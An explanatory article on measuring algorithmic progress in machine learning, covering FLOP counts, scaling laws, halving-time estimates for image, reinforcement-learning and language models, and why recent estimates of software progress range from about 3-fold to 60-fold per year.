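# Algorithmic Progress in Machine Learning: How Fast It Is, How It Follows Hardware, and Whether It Can Jump

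## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to become more efficient?

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Since about 2012, most of its successes, from recognising images to translating and writing text, have come from neural networks, and building a strong one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods that reduces this amount. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early attempt to measure it, found that by 2019 researchers could match a well-known 2012 image classifier with 44 times less computation. To interpret a figure like this, one must first define what is counted, which result is held fixed and which methods are compared.

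### Training, and what it costs

A neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for good values of these parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a training run by four components: the architecture (how the operations fit together), the data, an objective that scores the network's output, and a learning rule that changes the parameters. For a language model, the data are text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The score is the loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next.

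The parameters start at random values. The training program runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss, works out which way to change each parameter to reduce it, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Then it repeats these steps with the next batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) typically ran this loop 250,000 times per model in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

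Nearly all the work in the loop is multiplication and addition. One such operation on two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that its training takes. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for the total. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs roughly twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

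C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second would need almost 32 years to do this, which is why laboratories use thousands of chips at once.

A FLOP count measures how many floating-point operations a computation takes, not how much time, money or electricity it uses, so a chip that does the same multiplications twice as fast leaves the count unchanged. This is deliberate, because it separates improvements in the algorithm from improvements in the hardware. Hernandez and Brown point out that their count therefore misses the gains from less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and from programs that leave the chip idle less often.

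The rule fits pre-training best, the first large pass over text, in which a language model learns to predict tokens. Post-training is the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the learning rule strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can make the same pre-trained network far better at mathematics or programming, but that improvement doesn't show up in pre-training loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), whose estimate is the starting point for most later work, covers only pre-training for this kind of reason. The research group Epoch AI also notes that developers publish too little about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

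### Why error falls predictably

Suppose an engineer trains a series of networks by one method, each with more compute than the last, and picks a sensible network size and amount of data every time. The loss falls along a remarkably smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Its simplest form, which the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses, is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

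L∞ is a floor, the loss that remains no matter how much compute one uses, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. A sets the height of the curve and α sets its steepness. The excess loss above the floor follows a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the excess by the same proportion. Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, the excess loss is a straight line.

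The line is shallow. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curves without a floor, put α at about 0.05 for language models, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4% and multiplying it by ten lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. They saw no bend at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curve has to flatten somewhere before the loss reaches zero.

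There is no settled explanation for this regularity. Language has a few patterns that turn up constantly and a very long tail of rare ones. According to one popular explanation, a network learns the common patterns first, which each lower the loss a good deal, and then learns rarer ones, which lower it less and less. If the frequencies of the patterns follow a power law, so will the loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) presents this account as the rival to its own.

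Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a more exact version for the case where data are the limit. With more text, a network can detect fainter correlations between distant words and so use words further back. They calculated the exponent from two measured properties of a text collection: how quickly those correlations fade with distance, and how much each extra word of context helps prediction. They didn't fit anything to the loss curves, and the calculated exponent matched experiments on two small collections. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small networks on random walks through a random graph, which contain no power laws. The loss still fell as a power law, so power laws in the data cannot fully explain neural scaling laws.

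For measuring progress, explaining the curve matters less than knowing whether it holds beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the standard formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, which has separate terms for network size and data. The formula's predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs it was used to predict. Any efficiency estimate that extends an old method's curve to a compute budget at which the method was never run can have the same error.

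### The distance between two curves

Now someone invents a better method. Its curve lies below the old one, and there are two ways to say how far. One can fix the compute and ask how much lower the loss is, or fix the loss and ask how much less compute the new method needs. Researchers on algorithmic progress mostly take the horizontal distance, and its name here is the compute-efficiency gain:

gain = (compute the old method needs) ÷ (compute the new method needs), at the same performance

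A gain of 2 means the same result for half the compute.

This is preferable to the vertical distance mostly because a ratio of compute means the same thing in every task. Hernandez and Brown observe that performance is measured in different units, such as accuracy percentages, game ratings and translation scores, and that equal steps on one scale are not equally hard. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, for example, is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The ratio also reveals improvements that look trivial on the vertical axis. With an exponent of 0.05, a method that lowers the loss by only 3.4% is equivalent to doubling the compute.

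Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain over a chosen older method. If a laboratory uses 10^24 FLOP with a method eight times as efficient as the older one, its effective compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the older method would have needed that much to get the same result. An effective compute figure is meaningful only if the older method is specified.

Hernandez and Brown estimated how much more compute it would have taken to match the models of 2018 by scaling up those of 2012, with larger networks, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Over those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and efficiency in image recognition grew about 25-fold. Laboratories could run more operations and each operation achieved more, so the two gains multiply, giving a factor of about 7.5 million. Hernandez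 and Brown called this estimate speculative, which is reasonable because the 25-fold figure comes from a single task.

So far we have treated the gain as one number, which is right only if the two curves are parallel on the logarithmic graph. In that case, "how much more compute would the old method need to match the new one?" and "how much less would the new method need to match the old one?" have the same answer. Otherwise the answers can differ, though people often conflate the two questions, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the curves are not parallel for language models.

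### Chips, algorithms and data

A new model can outperform an old one because its developer used more chips, better chips, better algorithms or better data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates most of these factors in two steps. Hardware determines how much compute a given budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance a developer gets from that compute.

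A learning algorithm becomes more efficient when it needs less computation to reach the same performance, or performs better with the same computation. Buying more chips or running them for longer gives a developer more computation without changing the algorithm's efficiency. Better chips provide that computation for less money. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation per dollar of the graphics processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years.

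Data are harder to classify, because more data and better data have different effects. More tokens raise D in the formula above, and therefore compute, so adding them is movement along the curve. Better data (filtered text, a better mixture of sources, or text written for training) can improve performance without extra training compute, which shifts the curve just as a better algorithm would. Someone who knows only a model's training compute and test scores cannot tell better data from a better algorithm. Epoch AI therefore uses "software progress" to cover both algorithms and data, and considers the usual term, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer for what most studies have measured.

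### Halving times

Studies usually report the rate of algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. Suppose a result needs 10^24 FLOP today and the halving time is 8 months, close to what Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. After two years, or three halvings, the same result would need 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth as much.

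In general, with a halving time of h months, the requirement after t months is the starting figure times 2^(−t/h), and the improvement per year is a factor of 2^(12/h). For 8 months that is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. For 16 months it is 2^0.75, about 1.7. (Doubling the halving time takes the square root of the yearly factor; it does not cut the factor in half.)

| Halving time | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years, from 10^24 |
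|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 4 months | 8× | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 1.25 × 10^23 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5 × 10^23 |

The price of achieving a given result falls faster than the FLOP required, because chips improve as well. If the required FLOP falls eightfold in two years and computation per dollar doubles over the same period, the result costs one-sixteenth as much.

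A halving time is an average, so it doesn't show whether progress was steady or sudden. If the requirement falls eightfold in two years, the halving time is 8 months, whether the fall came from steady monthly improvements or from a single discovery after 23 months of no progress.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Such a rate can describe either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. Frontier progress is the rise in the best ability attainable with a given amount of training compute. Pilz and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of money. Their "access effect" shifts the curve of performance against spending to the left, which lets more people reach a known level. Their "performance effect" shifts the curve upward, which gives everyone better performance for the same spending.

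If the curves of loss against compute before and after an improvement are parallel, the compute saved at a given loss and the reduction in loss at a given budget are two measures of the same shift. Even so, the compute needed to match an earlier result can fall quickly while the best results improve slowly, partly because the curve is so flat. With the slope Kaplan and colleagues found, an eightfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss at the old budget by only about 10%. The practical value of that reduction is a separate question, since particular abilities may emerge abruptly while the loss declines smoothly, as Pilz and colleagues note.

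Followers also have help that the pioneers lacked. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, points to the data that a strong model can generate for smaller ones and to the encouragement of knowing that something is possible. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Gains from distillation therefore belong almost entirely to catch-up. A laboratory whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train can distil it into one that needs much less compute, but this does not give it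 a more capable model for its next 10^25 FLOP.

Catch-up is also much easier to measure than frontier progress, because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older methods, such as those of 2012, would have done with a budget that nobody tried at the time. Researchers usually estimate this by training a family of old-style models at affordable sizes and extrapolating their scaling law, which carries the risk already described.

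The frontier may have moved further than catch-up figures suggest. A catch-up measurement begins only when somebody has reached a result, so it leaves out whatever made that result possible. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early game-playing system. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, a later program built for that game, could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo needed. A series that begins with AlphaGo would not include that gain, and they suspect that such gains make up most of algorithmic progress.

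## How fast did training efficiency improve from 2012 to 2023?

Researchers have measured catch-up progress over these years in two ways. The first is to pick a score that an early model reached and measure how much less computation or data later methods need to reach it. This comparison is direct, but the result depends on the score chosen. The second is to collect published results at many different scores and fit a single formula to all of them, with the date as one of its inputs. This avoids having to choose a score and uses far more data, but it assumes that the formula is right.

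### Image recognition

AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, classified photographs from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training images. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet whose top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They then trained later architectures from scratch until each matched that accuracy, mostly using public code with its suggested settings. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image, the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training images), and the number of epochs needed.

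EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have become 11 times more efficient. The source of the savings varied by network. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took about 2.6 times as much compute, so it used only 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs, and each took half as much compute.

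The figure of 44 is sensitive to details of the experiment. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the calculated gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for every network except AlexNet. The usual schedule cuts the rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks reached the target accuracy in the next epoch. They reached it sooner when the rate declined more smoothly, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

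But a halving time depends on the logarithm of the gain, so it changes proportionally less than the gain does. A gain of 30 over seven years gives a halving time of 17 months, and a gain of 11, a quarter of the published figure, gives 24 months.

Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate for a harder target on the same images. Matching ResNet-50, a 2015 network that scored 92.9%, took 10 times less compute after four years, a halving every 17 months. Progress in translation was much faster. The Transformer, a 2017 architecture, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a halving every 6 months. Hernandez and Brown also calculated an eightfold gain in one year for the board game Go and a fivefold gain in two months for the video game Dota, but each gain came mostly from one research group improving its own system, so these rates don't describe a whole field. All of the tasks had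 attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress, and the paper leaves open whether neglected tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning, would show similar gains.

### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning requires trial and error as well as compute, and trials on a physical robot are slow, expensive and sometimes destructive. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, therefore measured how many samples, or individual steps of experience, each algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. He read the numbers off the training curves in published papers instead of retraining the algorithms, then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at each publication date.

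For a set of 57 Atari video games, the number of samples needed to match DQN, the 2015 system, halved every 11 months. Dorner repeated the calculation with three later systems as the target and got 10, 15 and 18 months. For simulated robots the halving time was 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and 4 to 9 months when it had only images to go on. (Later papers often shorten all this to "5 to 18 months", which is narrower than what he found.)

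These halving times are for samples, not compute. An algorithm can save samples by using a larger network or by training on each sample several times, and both require more FLOP. Progress was also uneven. Efficiency on Atari showed almost no improvement in 2016, then improved quickly in 2017 after researchers began to predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. Some of the apparent progress came from researchers focusing more on learning from little experience, rather than from new algorithms. Two of the best 2019 results with very little experience essentially used Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm, with different settings.

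Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects went from training on 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. The best Atari score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, but only every 23 months when training was limited to the original 200 million. Dorner attributes about half of the progress to using more samples, and the other half to better algorithms and more compute.

### A formula with the date in it

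Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, returned to ImageNet with the second approach. They extended an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers, using each network's accuracy as its inventors reported it, and took at most three networks from any one paper. Then they fitted a formula in which accuracy is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data. Each term is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The input to the compute curve is

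C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

The data curve has an input of the same form. Waiting a year raises C by α_year, and doubling the compute raises it by α_compute × ln 2. Progress in algorithms is therefore worth one doubling of compute every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years, which is the halving time. The fitted coefficients were 0.154 for compute and 0.159 for the year, which gives about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or refitting the formula to many random resamples of their data. The average halving time was 9 months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

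The estimated coefficient for progress in using data was small and could not be distinguished from zero. The analysis also assumed a constant rate of progress because there were too few early networks to estimate a changing one, so the result is not evidence that progress was steady.

### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown had found 16 for the same images. They think the main reason is that AlexNet's accuracy, the target Hernandez and Brown used, is easy to reach. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is close to the best accuracy achieved so far, an old method might need an astronomical amount of compute, or might never reach it, so algorithms seem to account for nearly everything. To show the size of the effect, Erdil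 and Besiroglu estimate the halving time for five levels of accuracy, this time counting only a network's first guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on that measure.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time in months | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The last row is not a reliable measure of how quickly the field was improving. The best networks trained without additional data reached only about 87%, so most methods could not reach 88% however much compute they used. At lower targets, the choice of target matters much less, which is consistent with the 16 and 17 months that Hernandez and Brown found for their two targets. The choice of target also can't fully explain the gap between 16 months and 9, since even the 60% row gives less than 8.

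A harder target does not always make progress look faster. In Dorner's Atari results, using stronger systems as the target mostly gave longer halving times. The simplest picture of algorithmic progress assumes that the curves of old and new methods are parallel, in which case the choice of threshold would not affect the measured rate of progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu also attribute the gap to their method capturing faster software libraries. This can only be partly right. A faster library doesn't change the number of operations in a training run, so it has no effect where they calculated compute from a network's design. But for some networks they had to estimate compute from how long the chips ran, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed. A faster library would shorten that time and make the network seem to have used fewer FLOP than it did.

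### Language models

The main source for language is Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of about 8 months was cited earlier. They collected more than 400 language models from some 200 papers and tested 25 of the models themselves. Their analysis needed each model's test score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, which were all available for about 231 models. The scores come from three standard tests of next-token prediction: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are built from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. Papers report the scores as perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

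Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, with its separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L∞ is again the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. To bring in algorithms, they supposed that a better method makes a network behave as though it had more parameters and more data than it really has. These effective quantities grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted in years from a reference date Y₀:

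N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here a and b are the yearly rates of progress in using parameters and data. Putting the effective quantities in place of the real ones gives the augmented scaling law:

L = L∞ + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

A network from 2020 can therefore have a lower loss than one from 2015 with the same N and D, and the fit gives the values of a and b that best account for such differences.

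Effective data double every ln 2 / b years and effective parameters every ln 2 / a years. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The real compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves in the same time. In the published fit, b is about 1.27 per year and a is practically zero, so the halving time is 6.6 months. The median over resampled datasets is 6.1 months.

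Only the combined rate of progress is reasonably well determined. The fit can't reliably separate progress in using data from progress in using parameters, because resamples with a high estimate for one had a low estimate for the other. These estimates therefore don't establish that language models improved almost entirely by learning more from the same data, which would be the opposite of what Erdil and Besiroglu found for images.

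Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, such as ones with separate rates for each test or with exponents that change over time. To compare the versions, they left out one language model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing score. Several versions predicted about equally well, so they preferred a simple one that gave a single rate of progress. Adding a floor or allowing for differences in vocabulary moved the median by less than a month. The definition of training data mattered more, as the median fell to 3 months when they measured it by every token the network saw, including repeats, instead of by the size of the dataset.

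### Why the published intervals differ

Ho and colleagues reported very different margins of error in the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS, they kept the 8 months but gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The wider interval looks odd because a 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one.

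Most of the difference between the intervals in the preprint and NeurIPS abstracts comes from quoting different calculations. Both versions of the paper contain an estimate from the preferred formula and a pooled estimate that combines several formulas. The preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred formula, and the NeurIPS abstract gives the pooled interval.

| Version and interval | Preferred formula, months | Pooled formulas, months |
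|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS, 90% | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| NeurIPS, 95% | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The rest of the difference comes from two substantive changes. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which shortened the medians. They also stopped pooling the ten best-predicting fits, as they had in the preprint, because some of those were the same formula with slightly different settings. For NeurIPS they pooled one fit from each distinct formula, so the result reflects more of the disagreement between formulas.

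The wider interval better reflects what the data can support, because the choice of formula is itself uncertain. It runs from a 64-fold gain every year to one of less than 1.5-fold, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. As a rough check, they looked for later models that matched an earlier one and compared the compute directly. This gave halving times of 12 months for one reference model and 17 for another, which are inside the interval but slower than the headline figure of 8 months. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month figure with later estimates of 3-fold and 4-fold gains per year, which are close to it.

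### Scaling against algorithms

Language models also improved because developers trained them with vastly more compute. There is no unique way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms, because their contributions interact. A better algorithm, for example, may lower the loss by different amounts in small and large networks. Two studies, one by Erdil and Besiroglu and one by Ho and colleagues, used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Starting with an old model, one changes the size, the data and the date to those of a newer model, one at a time, and records how much the predicted performance improves at each step. One then averages the results over every possible order of the changes.

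For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 5 to 40% of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to scaling. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, larger networks account for 50%, more data for 26%, and better use of data for 24%. From an early Transformer to GPT-2, algorithms account for 5%. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu give algorithms a larger share, usually 25 to 70%.

In both fields, algorithms' share of progress fell over time. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he thinks algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate while compute grew faster, which would explain the falling share. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change at the start of a given year, they saw a pronounced speed-up only for 2017, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

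Ho and colleagues estimate that physical training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Their halving time, extended over the same nine years, implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms. They call this extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, but such a pair would be unlikely because nobody in 2014 was training language models on enormous amounts of compute.

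### The Transformer

The Transformer is the largest single improvement that Ho and colleagues tried to measure. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. A Transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context, and in training it processes all of a passage's tokens in parallel.

The dataset had 103 Transformers and 127 other models, so Ho and colleagues could add a constant to the formula that multiplies the predicted loss if the model is a Transformer. They estimated that the Transformer reduces loss by 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, achieving even that small reduction with compute alone would take much more of it. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, they estimated a 9.6-fold gain in compute efficiency, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5 (the preprint had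 7.2). If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, a 9.6-fold gain takes about two years. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of progress.

The figure is rough. Some of the other formulas gave a much larger gain. Transformers also do particularly well on long passages, and Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of text each model could process. They add that the Transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively, in which case some of the progress they credit to scaling also depended on the Transformer.

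### What the fitted formulas assume

Both fitted formulas contain the date but nothing about who trained the model, so they treat all developers as having equally good software at any given time. If two laboratories publish in the same month and use the same N and D, the augmented scaling law predicts the same loss for both, and any difference between their methods counts as noise. This matters little if good methods are spread evenly over large and small training runs. If the laboratories with the best methods also run the largest ones, the fit will attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute, and the estimated halving time will tend to be too long. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hernandez and Brown, and separately Dorner, avoid the assumption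 of equal software by following the best method at each date, so their rates describe progress at the leading edge rather than by the typical developer.

The estimated effect of date also includes everything else that changed over time, such as testing habits and data quality. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing some of the odd formatting in WikiText-103 before testing a model can lower it by as much. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of one GPT-3 copy, without enlarging the dataset, cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, which equals more than three years of progress at that rate. Ho and colleagues argue that testing habits cannot have shifted enough from year to year to produce the whole trend, which seems right. But they cannot separate better data from better algorithms, so their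 8-month figure is an estimate of software progress that includes both.

The other assumption is that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale. In the augmented scaling law, the factors e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and e^(b(Y − Y₀)) depend only on the year, so a network trained with 10^18 FLOP gets the same multiplier as one trained with 10^25. Yet about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, far below the largest runs of 2023. There were already signs that the assumption fails. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a miniature Transformer for images did poorly when given only the compute of a 1989 handwriting-recognition network. Ho and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla rule for balancing network size against data saves a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 but 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic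 Progress in AI* later suggested that scale-dependent improvements make up much of the total. If so, a developer with a small budget has gained considerably less since 2012 than a halving every 8 months implies.

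## How fast is it improving now, and why do estimates disagree?

The 8-month estimate is based on how well language models published up to 2023 predict the next token. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, and that measure doesn't capture the gains. Researchers who study recent progress therefore mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score for success. Their estimates for 2023 to 2025 range from about a 3-fold to about a 60-fold reduction per year in the training compute needed for a given score. After two years, the same score would need a ninth of the compute at the low estimate and 1/3,600 at the high one.

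### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. At first nearly every model scores close to zero, and before long the best ones get almost everything right, so no single test can compare models released several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four of the benchmarks, and assumed that

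score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes that point.

They then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. If a third model took both tests, its scores help show how much harder one test is than the other. The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

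On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% for them on WinoGrande, a small difference. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%.

The highest ability of any model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their scale with the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Ability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. But a single number can't capture some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted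 on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### Fitting a formula

The statistical method relates ability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k measures how strongly ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same ability.

The first step is to measure k. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within the same family, meaning models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, so they differed mainly in compute. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises ability by 0.39.

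Next, they subtracted k × ln(F) from the ability of each model whose training compute they knew, which left b. Among the models that set new records for ability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising b by 0.297 has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, so their main estimate is 6× a year.

The answer depends heavily on k. If k is low, meaning that compute does little for ability, larger training runs account for less of the observed improvement, so b must be larger. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute. The slope from LLaMA 2 (k = 0.20) gives 4× a year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 (k = 0.12) gives 20×. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

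They also tried other ways of finding k. Fitting one slope to all models with known compute gave a k of 0.22 and progress of only 2.7× a year. This probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes gains from methods as well as from compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20× a year. The same scores can therefore yield estimates from 2.7× to 20×, depending on how one divides the improvement between compute and methods.

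Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also fitted a statistical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI lists their result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. They measured ability by METR's time horizon and attributed 46% of its growth to algorithms and the rest to compute.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other method needs no formula for ability. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He chose a threshold, such as 20 points, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Of the models that reached it, he kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier one. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and its slope gave the yearly fall in compute.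 For 20 points, there were eight such models between March 2023 and July 2025, and the fall was 8.6× a year.

Scher repeated this for thresholds five points apart. The line for 50 points uses two models and gives 2.1× a year, while the line for 45 points uses six models, all released within seven months, and gives about 30,000×. The median over all thresholds was 16×. Scher also averaged the slopes with weights he chose by judgement, which gave 57×, the source of the "60×" in the title. Much of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the 45-point line. Without it, the same weights would give about 25×. The median is the better summary because one extreme line has little effect on it.

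Ho, Denain and colleagues had already tried the same method on their own scale. They divided the scale into overlapping bands of ability, and the ten bands with enough models gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They considered this less reliable than their formula and put it in an appendix. Scher objected that the formula takes its slope from just 12 models. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't make his lines more reliable, because each is based on two to eight models, even though his analysis uses more models overall.

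An example from 2025 shows how easily such a line can go wrong. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well and had used about 5 times less training compute. If the compute needed falls 5-fold every month, then over a year it falls by a factor of 5 multiplied by itself 12 times:

5^12 ≈ 244 million

Ho, Denain and colleagues mention this pair as a warning. It is far more likely that the two companies' software differed in quality at the time than that anyone discovered a 5-fold improvement that month.

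A gain of g over t months is equivalent to g^(12/t) per year, and any multiplicative error in g is raised to the same power. If the real difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 was 2.5-fold, the annual figure drops from 244 million to about 60,000. If the two models had been 30 months apart, the same error would have changed the annual figure by only about a third.

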